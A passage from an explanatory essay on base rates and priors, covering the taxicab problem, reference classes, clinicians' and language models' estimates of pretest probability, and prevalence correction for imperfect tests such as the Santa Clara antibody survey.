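The median and most common answer was 0.80. When the experimenters left out the witness, almost everyone answered 0.15. In another version, the two companies are equally large but green cabs are involved in 85% of the accidents. The median answer was 0.60, although Tversky and Kahneman regard 0.41 as correct for both this version and the original.

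The answer of 0.41 to the original problem depends on several assumptions:

- Cab for cab, the two companies were equally likely to have a driver at that spot who would hit someone and leave.
- The cab belonged to one of the two companies.
- The witness was as accurate on the night as in the court's test, and would have come forward whatever the colour.
- "Correct 80% of the time" means that the witness recognises 80% of blue cabs and 80% of green ones. If it meant that 80% of the witness's reports of blue are right, the answer would be 0.80 with no further calculation.

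Gelman makes a similar point in his blog post *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs*. He notes that neither version is fully specified and that both rely on unstated assumptions of independence or random sampling. The table shows how much the first assumption matters.

| Risk of a hit-and-run per blue cab, compared with a green one | Prior for blue | After the witness |
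|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Equal | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Double | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 5.7 times | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A company's share of accidents is better evidence for the prior than its share of cabs, because it already reflects how much and how carefully the company's drivers drive. The people who gave the accident figures more weight may have noticed this difference between the two versions. But anyone who answers 0.80 in the original problem is reasoning as if blue cabs were almost six times as dangerous as green ones.

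### Is it a mistake to ignore the base rate?

In *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. J. Cohen defended the people who answer 0.80. He argued that the share of cabs in a city need not be the right prior for a particular cab, and gave a medical example. A patient has either disease A or disease B, and A is 19 times as common. A test that identifies each disease correctly 80% of the time indicates B. With prior odds of 19 to 1, Bayes' theorem gives A a probability of 19/23, or 83%. Cohen thought the patient should still choose the treatment for B, because the overall frequency matters to a hospital administrator but has no causal influence on this patient's illness.

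If every patient whose test indicates B follows this advice, most will get the wrong treatment. Among 2,000 patients, 1,900 have A and 100 have B, and the test indicates B for 380 of those with A and 80 of those with B. If all 460 choose the treatment for B, 380 get the wrong one. This reasoning may not apply to a patient who knows something that sets them apart from the other 459, such as a family history of B. Cohen was right that a stated frequency can be the wrong prior, but showing that it is wrong takes evidence about the case, not just ignorance of causes.

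Sherry (2005), in *Bayes's Theorem and Reliability*, responds to another defence of 0.80, that the court's test already measured how far jurors can trust the report. Sherry points out that the test measured two abilities, recognising a blue cab and recognising a green one. The jurors don't know which ability the witness was using that night, so they need a prior for the cab's colour. They should raise the prior that the cab was blue if they hear that blue cabs have more accidents or are more common in that part of town.

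The people who saw no witness's report started at 0.15, which makes it less likely that the other participants had their own reasons for starting near 1/2. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, also found answers that are hard to explain by any choice of prior. She told 29 people that two witnesses, one 80% accurate and the other 70% accurate, had both named the rarer colour. Twenty-four answered 75%, the average of the two. A second witness who agrees should make that colour more probable, but 75% is lower than the 80% that people usually give after hearing from the first witness alone.

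Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the most relevant item dominate, combining items only when they seem equally relevant. To test this, she replaced the eyewitness with a pedestrian who had heard an intercom in the cab, and told participants that 80% of the rarer cabs and 20% of the others had intercoms. The arithmetic was the same, but the median answer fell to 48%. The intercom percentages describe whole fleets, as the base rate does, whereas the eyewitness describes this particular cab. Her explanation accounts for how people reason but doesn't justify it, since the intercom evidence is exactly as strong as the eyewitness's.

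Koehler (1996) reviewed this research in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* and concluded that psychologists had overstated the fallacy. People almost always give base rates some weight, and how much depends on the task and how they picture it. Koehler added that few tasks clearly fit the textbook calculation. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) accepted much of the critique but defended Bayes' theorem as the standard for judging answers. Koehler (1997) replied to another critic in *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research*, arguing that researchers should stop taking Bayesian use of base rates as their default hypothesis. Gigerenzer (1991) had gone further in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, arguing that most of the supposed errors break no rule of probability and that researchers had called them errors because they ignored the difference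 between single cases and relative frequencies.

In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), a comment on Koehler, Levi distinguishes between being required to set a credence equal to a base rate and being permitted to. A random draw requires it. The cab problem, as worded, at most permits it, so we can't fault someone merely for starting from a prior other than 0.15. But someone who accepts 0.15 and then disregards it once a witness testifies has made an error.

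### Which population?

John Venn described a deeper difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every person belongs to countless groups, and the frequencies in those groups differ. Venn imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. For John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, direct inference gives a 90% chance of harm from the first group and a 90% chance of benefit from the second.

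The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who thought all probabilities are frequencies, called the group we choose the reference class. He recommended the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics, which is sensible when that class is large. Bar-Hillel notes that someone who knows the share of blue cabs in the part of town where the accident happened may use it instead of the city's share. But she adds that if the local share is only an estimate, we can't discard the city's figure.

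Suppose we have seen only ten cabs in that district and four were blue. Under Reichenbach's rule, we must decide whether ten cabs count as reliable statistics, and then use one figure or the other. A hierarchical model uses both, estimating each group partly from its own data and partly from the other groups. The weights depend on how much districts differ. If their shares of blue cabs average 15% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, we can represent them by Beta(7.5, 42.5), and the beta-binomial rule gives 11.5/60, or about 0.19, for this district.

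| Source of the prior | Prior for blue | After the witness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Ten cabs in the district | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Both, if districts differ by about 5 points | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Both, if districts differ by about 20 points | 0.36 | 0.69 |

The narrowest reference class is a good guide when groups differ greatly or the narrow group is well documented, and a poor one otherwise.

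Reichenbach's advice doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with John Smith. Bar-Hillel gave 117 people a problem of this kind. They were told that in a school of social sciences, 80% of doctoral students are men and 70% of sociology students are women, and were asked for the chance that a doctoral student in sociology is a man. The median answer was 55%, midway between the 80% of doctoral students and the 30% of sociology students who are men. About 40% of participants relied on only one of the figures, and they were evenly split between the two. Strictly, any answer is possible, because the problem doesn't include how the two groups overlap.

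We can get further by adding an assumption. If studying for a doctorate and choosing sociology are independent among the men, and also among the women, then

odds for both groups together = (odds for doctoral students × odds for sociology students) / odds for the whole school

The odds that a student is a man are 4 to 1 for doctoral students and 3 to 7 for sociologists. If half of the whole school are men, the probability that a doctoral student in sociology is a man is 12/19, or 0.63. If 70% are men, it is 0.42. The problem doesn't give the school's overall percentage of men, and few people would think to ask for it.

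Logistic regression applies the same idea to individual records. In its simplest form it adds up contributions on the logarithmic scale:

log odds = b₀ + b₁ × (doctoral student) + b₂ × (sociology student)

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. The analyst estimates the three coefficients from the records of every student in the school, including those who belong to only one of the two groups. The analyst no longer has to pick a reference class, but must choose the variables and decide whether a doctorate makes the same difference in sociology as elsewhere. Two reasonable models can therefore give John Smith different priors. But we can compare the models' forecasts with what happens to new cases, which is an advantage over choosing a class by hand.

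Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem isn't confined to people who define probability as frequency. He thought any theory for assigning a probability to a single case must specify which of the case's properties count, and that a purely subjective theory avoids the problem only by leaving us without guidance. His solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. The probabilities of harm given that Smith is English and given that he is consumptive are then both correct, and they don't conflict. But Smith still has to decide whether to board the ship. The usual advice is to condition on everything he knows about himself, but no one has statistics for a class that narrow.

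### Base rates for scientific hypotheses

Some writers extend direct inference from cabs and patients to scientific claims. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), John Ioannidis treated the hypotheses that a field tests as a population in which some share is true. Suppose that true and false hypotheses stand in the ratio R = 1/10, that studies detect 80% of true effects (their power), and that 5% of studies of false hypotheses give a positive result. Ignoring bias, the odds that a positive finding is true are

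(power / false positive rate) × R = (0.80/0.05) × 1/10 = 1.6

which is a probability of 62%. With a power of 20% it falls to 29%. The calculation is the same as for a diagnostic test, with R in place of the odds of disease.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos reject this use of base rates. In Mayo's best-known example, a student called Isaac does very well on a test of readiness for college but comes from a town where hardly anyone is ready. If we treat Isaac as a random draw from the town, the probability that he is ready remains low despite his excellent results. Mayo thinks the record of other students or hypotheses should not cancel strong evidence about the one being tested.

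Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, responds to the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein, who had used examples of diagnostic testing to attack standard significance testing. In Achinstein's example, one person in ten million has a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases and gives false positives in 0.002% of healthy people. If a woman called Joan tests positive, the probability that she has the disease is only 0.4%. Spanos objects that "Joan has the disease" is not a statistical hypothesis. If Joan was picked at random, her having the disease is an event, and her test result is a single observation. A statistical hypothesis concerns a fixed but unknown feature of the process that produced the data, such as whether more than 5% of people who test positive are ill. In the frequentist theory that Spanos defends, such a hypothesis has no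 probability, and therefore no base rate that a significance test could neglect.

This objection won't persuade a Bayesian, who routinely gives probabilities to fixed unknowns. It also doesn't affect Ioannidis's main conclusion, which is about the share of true findings in a whole literature. But Mayo and Spanos have the stronger argument when 62% is used as the credence in one particular finding. Nobody picked the hypothesis at random, and it belongs to many reference classes, such as all hypotheses in psychology or all those with a well-understood mechanism. Even R is a guess, because nobody has a list of which hypotheses in those classes are true, whereas a doctor can count cases of a disease.

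Spanos also points out that if Joan asked for the test, she is no longer a typical member of the population, so the model of that population doesn't describe her. This applies to patients whatever one thinks of significance tests. People who ask for a test often have symptoms or an affected relative, and the disease may be many times more common among them than in their city as a whole.

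## The pretest probability of disease in one patient

Doctors call the prior for one patient the pretest probability, and the posterior the posttest probability. The earlier examples used only the likelihood ratio for a positive result, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). A negative result has its own:

(1 − sensitivity) / specificity

### One test in two clinics

A test with a sensitivity of 0.875 and a specificity of 0.90 has likelihood ratios of 8.75 for a positive result and 0.14 for a negative one. Suppose a general practice and a specialist clinic each use it to test 8,000 people. The disease's prevalence is 1% among those tested at the practice and 25% among those at the clinic.

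| | General practice | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 80 | 2,000 |
| Of these, positive | 70 | 1,750 |
| Healthy people who test positive | 792 | 600 |
| Probability of disease after a positive result | 70/862 = 8% | 1,750/2,350 = 74% |
| Probability of disease after a negative result | 10/7,138 = 0.1% | 250/5,650 = 4% |

A patient who tests positive at the practice is still less likely to be ill than an untested patient at the clinic. A doctor who moved from the clinic to the practice and kept using the clinic's prior would tell everyone with a positive result that they were probably ill, but 92% of them would be healthy.

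### Where the number can come from

Medical schools teach students to start from a pretest probability. But nobody has described a standard method for estimating one, according to *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021).

The simplest choice of pretest probability is the prevalence of the disease in the population. This suits screening, where a clinic invites people who have no symptoms. It is usually too low for a patient who has come in with symptoms. Even for screening, the prevalence is only an estimate.

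Clinicians can usually estimate the pretest probability better from the share of patients with the same complaint, in the same kind of clinic, who turn out to have the disease. A figure from the wrong setting can mislead because prevalence differs between primary care clinics and referral hospitals. Suitable figures are hard to find for many conditions. Narrowing the group further, say to women under 50 with chest pain at one practice, raises the reference class problem again and leaves fewer patients to count.

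Prediction rules combine several facts about a patient. The revised Geneva score, for example, applies to patients who may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. As Heston and Hwang (2026) describe in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, a patient gets 1 point for being over 65, 3 for pain in one leg, 3 for a heart rate from 75 to 94 or 5 for a faster one, and further points for five other findings. A total of 0 to 3 means a low probability, 4 to 10 an intermediate one and 11 or more a high one. A 70-year-old with a heart rate of 88 and pain in one leg scores 7, an intermediate probability. Researchers have validated the score by checking it on patients other than those they used to build it.

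Rules have their own weaknesses. The Geneva score puts patients with 4 and 10 points in the same class. A doctor gets the probability for a class from the share of its patients who had an embolism in an earlier study, and her own patients may be different. Good rules exist for only a few diseases, and people don't always pick the right rule. In *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025), two human annotators chose the right medical calculator for 79.5% of 100 questions. Some rules also include judgement. The score on the Wells rule, a common alternative to the Geneva score, depends partly on whether the doctor considers another diagnosis more likely.

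A doctor's own judgement can take account of details that no rule includes, but it can also be wrong. Beckwith, Danis and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization*, put judgement into a formula. Their software ranks N = 8,297 rare genetic diseases. An earlier version gave each disease the same pretest probability, 1/N or about 0.012%, as the principle of indifference would recommend. In the new version, a clinician who suspects a group of k diseases chooses a number a for the strength of the suspicion. The pretest probabilities are then

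(1 + a)/(N + ak) for each disease in the group

1/(N + ak) for every other disease

With a = 5 and a group of two diseases, each disease has a pretest probability of 6/8,307, or about 0.072%. If the patient's symptoms and genes give a likelihood ratio of 10,000 for one of them, its posttest probability is 88%, compared with 55% under the equal priors.

On 787 published cases, the adjustment moved the correct diagnosis up the ranking. But the researchers chose groups that included the correct disease, so they measured only the benefit of a correct hunch. A wrong hunch can push the correct disease down, because the diseases in the chosen group gain a factor of six. Beckwith and colleagues advise users who find no promising diagnosis to try other settings, including a = 0.

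### When the test's accuracy depends on the patients

The two-clinic calculation made the common simplifying assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes the two measures as "inherently stable" for practical purposes, but notes that prevalence may affect them indirectly.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why the assumption often fails. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Suppose diabetes is defined as a fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L. A test that measures glucose with some error will mostly misclassify people close to that threshold. In a specialist clinic, many diseased patients are well above the threshold, so the test detects them, but many healthy patients are just below it and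 test positive by mistake. In the general population, more of the diseased people are borderline and most healthy people are far below the threshold. A test developed in a specialist clinic therefore tends to have lower sensitivity and higher specificity in general practice.

Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which accuracy varied with prevalence in about a third. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. If that pattern held across the 24-point difference in prevalence between the practice and the specialist clinic, a test with a specificity of 0.90 at the practice would have a specificity of 0.78 to 0.88 at the clinic. With sensitivity unchanged, a positive result at the clinic would then mean a 57% to 70% chance of disease instead of 74%.

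How researchers recruit patients also matters, because it affects a test's measured sensitivity and specificity. In a hypothetical example from the same article, one study of a test for bacterial infection compares 40 infected hospital patients with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another study, in a general population, reports a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. For a patient with a pretest probability of 10%, the probability of infection after a positive result is 78% by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's. Even with the right prior, a doctor can therefore get a very wrong posterior if the test's accuracy was measured in a different kind of patient.

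A single patient characteristic can affect both the pretest probability and the likelihood ratio. One study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease found a positive likelihood ratio of 17.0 in patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but 3.8 in those with higher pressure. A doctor who uses blood pressure to set the pretest probability may also need it to choose the likelihood ratio.

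### How well do practitioners estimate it?

Morgan and colleagues surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners between June 2018 and November 2019: 290 residents (doctors still in training), 202 attending physicians (doctors who have finished training), and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Each read four short cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result, and after a negative result. A panel of physicians set the correct ranges from published research, preferring recent systematic reviews.

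The researchers also divided each person's posttest odds by their pretest odds. This gives the likelihood ratio that the person had in effect applied, called the imputed likelihood ratio, and so separates a wrong prior from wrong updating. The table shows the practitioners' medians, with the panel's figures in brackets.

| Case and test | Pretest probability | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio |
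|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 4.8 (2.6) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 44.3 (13–33) | 1.0 (0.05–0.24) |
| Cardiac ischaemia, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 21.0 (2.0–2.7) | 0.6 (0.5–0.6) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 9.0 (9.0) | 0.1 (0.1) |

All four pretest estimates were too high by the panel's standard, and Morgan and colleagues attribute most of the error in the post-test estimates to this. We check this for a positive result in the next table by correcting one component at a time, using the top of each of the panel's ranges.

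| Case | Practitioners' prior and ratio | Only the prior corrected | Only the ratio corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 95% | 78% | 91% | 65% |
| Breast cancer | 70% | 12% | 63% | 9% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 70% | 49% | 23% | 11% |
| Urinary infection | 69% | 8% | 69% | 8% |

The practitioners' own median answers were 95%, 50%, 70% and 80%, which differ from the first column because medians don't combine exactly. The prior is the larger problem in three cases. For cardiac ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart, the larger problem is that the practitioners treated a weak test as a strong one. They also made a serious error with negative mammograms, where the imputed ratio of 1.0 means that the typical practitioner did not lower the estimate at all.

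In a fifth question, respondents estimated the probability of disease after a positive result, given a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The correct answer is 2%, but the median answer was 95%. Because the question gave the prevalence, which serves as the prior, the error was entirely in the updating.

The study can't show how often these practitioners misjudge real patients. The researchers wrote the cases, so there were no patients to follow up, and the correct answers are a panel's reading of the literature. In the urinary case, a 65-year-old man has foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. The panel's range of 0 to 1% depends on not counting bacteria without symptoms as an infection, a distinction that became established gradually. A practitioner who answered 20% may have used a broader definition rather than misjudged a frequency.

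The patient in the pneumonia case was a smoker with a fever of 38.9°C, a productive cough and reduced breath sounds on one side. The right prior depends on which patients in the literature resemble her. In addition, many of the practitioners worked in academic medicine, where patients are often sicker, so their estimates may have suited their own patients better than the panel's would have. These explanations are less convincing for the breast cancer case, where the patient was a 45-year-old with no symptoms or specific risk factors.

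The imputed ratios also need some caution. Someone who starts at 80% has little room to raise their estimate, so Morgan and colleagues warn that the apparently accurate updating for pneumonia and urinary infection could be an artefact.

Clinicians can also differ greatly from one another. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted the same 30 written cases into three classes of cardiovascular risk. Their agreement with the reference answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A patient's risk class would have depended on which clinician she saw, though risk class is not the same as pretest probability.

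### Language models as judges of pretest probability

In October 2023, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues ran each case from the practitioner survey 100 times on OpenAI's large language model GPT-4 (*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, 2023). Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues repeated this with o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 (*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, 2024). The table shows median pretest estimates.

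| Case | Panel | Practitioners | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Urinary infection | 0–1% | 20% | 26% | 15% |

The models' estimates were closer than the practitioners' for breast cancer and ischaemia, but were also far too high for the other two cases. The question presented the urinary case as a possible infection, and Rodman and colleagues think that GPT-4's answer followed this framing, whereas some practitioners recognised it as misleading. GPT-4 answered the fifth question correctly, so it could apply Bayes' theorem when given the prior. These comparisons rely on the same panel's answers, which were published in 2021 and may have been in the models' training data.

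Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, used the records of 660 hospital patients to ask two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure. Physicians had established the diagnoses by reviewing the patients' charts. The models' percentages distinguished patients with a condition from those without it about as well as guessing would. A conventional statistical classifier trained on the hospital's own records did better. Both language models are much weaker than current ones, so the size of the gap may be out of date. But the classifier had also learned how common each condition was in that hospital, and a better language model would not automatically have that information.

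*MoBayes* (2026) suggests that a language model's prior for a disease reflects how often medical writing in its training text mentions the disease, rather than how often patients have it. The paper gives this as the reason one model did poorly on rare diseases.

Telling a language model about the clinical setting can change its diagnoses. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* (2025), Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues gave 322 radiology quiz cases to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August 2024. The correct diagnosis was among its three suggestions in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when they told the model that the cases came from a quiz that favours rare diseases, and fell to 59.9% when the prompt described a primary care clinic. Both changes are in the direction Bayes' theorem predicts, but the researchers didn't ask for probabilities, so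 we can't tell whether the model adjusted by the right amount.

Newer models can still be inconsistent. Between June and August 2026, Heston and Hwang described all 384 possible combinations of the Geneva score's findings to Claude Opus 4.8, without naming the score. When they asked for the weight of each finding, the model gave the published points every time. When they asked it to classify the patients, it agreed with the score on 63% of them if the prompt listed only the findings that were present, and on 42% if the prompt also listed those that were absent. With the longer description, the model rated 24% of the score's high-risk patients as low risk. The study had no record of who had an embolism, so disagreeing with the score doesn't prove the model wrong, but when the model puts the same patient in two different classes, at least one must be wrong.

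*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tested whether language models' stated probabilities are coherent. Coherence requires a current probability to equal the average of the possible later ones. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout typically broke this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the true frequencies. The language models' diagnoses also contained information about the patients that their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

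Stated probabilities can be more dependable in other tasks. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was correct every time it gave its answer a probability of at least 0.90, which it did in 44% of the diagnostic cases. But these probabilities express the model's confidence in its own diagnosis of a written case. A real patient's pretest probability also depends on how common the disease is at the clinic where she is tested.

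## Diagnostic tests when prevalence and accuracy are uncertain

If 5 of a clinic's 20 recent patients had a disease, the prevalence among all its patients could easily be 12% or 45%. The prevalence, which a doctor uses as the prior probability that a patient has the disease, is therefore uncertain and needs its own prior. The test's sensitivity and specificity need priors too, because researchers also estimate them from samples.

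### An interval for the posttest probability

Let p₀ be the prevalence, p₁ the sensitivity and p₂ the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. The probability of disease after a positive result is

θ = p₀p₁ / (p₀p₁ + (1 − p₀)p₂)

In 1999 the psychiatrist Douglas Mossman asked Berger how to put an interval around θ when all three proportions come from samples. Mossman and Berger (2001), in *Intervals for Posttest Probabilities*, compared five methods. The one that Berger had suggested gives each proportion the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), and then needs only random numbers:

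1. For each proportion, draw a random value from its posterior, Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½), where x is the count and n the sample size.
2. Put the three values into the formula to get one value of θ.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the results. The 250th and 9,750th values are the limits of a 95% interval.

Suppose that 18 of 20 diseased people and 2 of 20 healthy people tested positive in earlier studies, and that 5 of the clinic's 20 patients have the disease. The observed proportions give θ, the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease, a value of 0.75. The posteriors are Beta(5.5, 15.5) for prevalence, Beta(18.5, 2.5) for sensitivity and Beta(2.5, 18.5) for the false-positive rate, and the resulting interval for θ runs from about 0.39 to 0.95. With the same proportions in samples of 2,000, it would run from 0.72 to 0.78. In the small samples, the false-positive rate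 accounts for about 62% of the variance of θ on the log odds scale, prevalence for 37% and sensitivity for 1%.

Mossman was not a Bayesian and wanted an interval with the right coverage. A simulation therefore counted how often each method's 95% interval missed the true θ across many data sets, with 20 people in each of the three samples. The table shows the percentage of intervals that missed, which should be 5%, for three sets of true values. The log odds and delta methods are standard normal approximations, and the Gart–Nam procedure is more elaborate.

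| Method | Prevalence 25%, sensitivity 75%, false-positive rate 25% | Prevalence 10%, sensitivity 90%, false-positive rate 10% | Prevalence 50%, sensitivity 90%, false-positive rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys priors | 5.6% | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| Gart–Nam | 5.3% | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Delta | 5.1% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Log odds | 3.1% | 0.2% | 4.4% |

The Bayesian method's total miss rate varies the least, staying between 4.7% and 5.6%, and its intervals were also shorter on average. Berger says it clearly does better than any of the others, but that is too strong for the first set of values, where the delta and Gart–Nam intervals are slightly closer to the target. With the second set, the log odds method misses only 0.2% of the time because its intervals are far too wide. With the third, almost all of its misses are on the same side.

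A doctor can give a patient a single probability of disease despite this uncertainty. Putting the posterior means of the three proportions (0.262, 0.881 and 0.119) into the formula gives 0.72 for the next patient who tests positive. The interval indicates how far that figure might move after larger studies. Some writers have instead concluded from the uncertainty that posttest probabilities may be of no use for individual patients, a view that *On Uncertainty in Medical Testing* (2022) attributes to Baron.

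### Correcting a survey for wrong results

Mossman's method requires a sample in which someone has established who is really ill. A survey of a town usually has only the test results. If π is the true prevalence, the expected share of positive results is

p = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

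π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a town where 14% test positive has an estimated prevalence of 0.09/0.85, or 10.6%. If only 3% test positive, the estimate is −0.02/0.85, or −2.4%. The estimate is negative whenever the share of positives is below the false-positive rate, here 5%. This can easily happen by chance in a town with little disease, or because the assumed specificity is too low.

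In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the correction to 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, of whom 12, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. A validation study, which compares a test with a more reliable one, had found a sensitivity of 208/221 and a specificity of 31/32. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval would run from about −5% to 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. One more false positive among them would have lowered the estimate to −1.0%.

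A Bayesian analysis avoids negative estimates of prevalence because the prior gives no probability to values below 0. It also needs priors for sensitivity and specificity, which can matter much more than the prior for prevalence.

### One proportion and three unknowns

Suppose that 14% of a very large sample test positive, but nobody knows how accurate the test is. Prevalence could be 10.6% if the test has the sensitivity and specificity used above, 28% if it detects half of all infections and never gives a false positive, or zero if its specificity is 86%. All three explanations make the data equally probable, so testing more people cannot distinguish them. Statisticians call such unknowns non-identifiable. Part of the prior's influence therefore remains even with a million observations, whereas 1,000 were enough to almost erase it in the earlier beta-binomial examples.

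*Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) estimates how many of 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983 carried *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. Stool examinations found the worm in 25% of the refugees, while a blood test for antibodies was positive in 77%. There was no reference test, or gold standard, to settle who was infected.

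A panel of specialists drew on published studies and clinical experience to give 95% ranges for the accuracy of each test. For the stool examination, they put sensitivity at 5–45% and specificity at 90–100%. For the blood test, the ranges were 65–95% and 35–100%. Joseph and colleagues turned each range into a beta distribution and gave prevalence a flat prior.

| Data | Median prevalence | 95% interval |
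|---|---|---|
| Stool examination only | 74% | 41–98% |
| Blood test only | 80% | 23–99% |
| Both | 76% | 52–91% |

The stool examination found worms in a quarter of the refugees, but the median estimate of prevalence is about three quarters because the specialists believed that the examination misses most infections. Someone who thought its sensitivity was 70% and its specificity 95% would estimate a prevalence of 30% from the same results.

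Using both tests helps but does not remove the dependence on priors. The four possible combinations of results supply three independent proportions, but there are now five unknowns. When Joseph and colleagues widened all the prior ranges for accuracy by 10 percentage points, the lower limit for prevalence fell from 52% to 41%. The calculation also assumes that the two tests err independently, which may be wrong if both tend to miss light infections.

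Fixing a test's accuracy at its best estimate is also a choice of prior, one that puts all the probability on a single value. For the blood test, fixing the sensitivity at 80% and the specificity at 70% narrows the interval for prevalence from 23–99% to 78–99%, but only because it ignores the uncertainty about the test's accuracy.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

The same problem became a public controversy in April 2020, when a Stanford-led team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. Fifty (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the county's population, the team reported a prevalence of 2.5% to 4.2%. This implied that there were 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases, and that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, compared with estimates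 of 0.5% to 1% from areas with outbreaks. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the data in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*.

The next table applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the 50 positive results, assuming a sensitivity of 82.8%.

| Assumed specificity | Expected false positives if nobody is infected | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.8% |
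| 99.5% | 17 | 1.2% |
| 99.0% | 33 | 0.6% |
| 98.5% | 50 | 0.0% |
| 98.3% | 57 | −0.2% |

The team first relied on 401 samples known to contain no antibodies, of which 2 had tested positive. That suggests a specificity of 99.5%, but *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020) gives a 95% interval of 98.3% to 99.9%, which covers almost the whole table. Even the choice of formal prior changes the number of false positives expected from these samples in a survey of 3,330 uninfected people, which is 25 under a flat prior, 21 under the Jeffreys prior and 17 under Jaynes's.

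Gelman and Carpenter combined flat priors for prevalence, sensitivity and specificity with the survey and these first validation data. Their 95% interval for prevalence was 0 to 1.8%, before any adjustment for who took part. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reports that the posterior has a second peak at zero, which explains why approximations such as the delta method can understate the uncertainty.

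In a revised version, Bendavid and colleagues pooled three studies of sensitivity and 13 of specificity. The specificity studies had 16 false positives in 3,324 samples, so the pooled specificity was again 99.5%, now with an interval of 99.2% to 99.7%. The estimated prevalence was 1.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%. Weighting the sample to match the county raised the estimate to 2.8%. The published article, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), kept both estimates.

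### How much does accuracy vary between studies?

Pooling assumes that the test was equally accurate in every study. The separate counts in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) make this hard to believe. Seven of the specificity studies had no false positives in 2,412 samples, while the other six had 16 in 912, or 1.8%. One of the seven had 1,102 samples. If the false-positive rate were the same everywhere, a study of that size would have only about one chance in 200 of finding no false positives. The estimated prevalence in Santa Clara is 1.8% if the test performed there as it did in those seven studies, but negative if it performed as it did in the other six.

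Gelman and Carpenter therefore used a hierarchical model, in which each study has its own specificity:

log odds of specificity in study j ~ normal(μ, σ)

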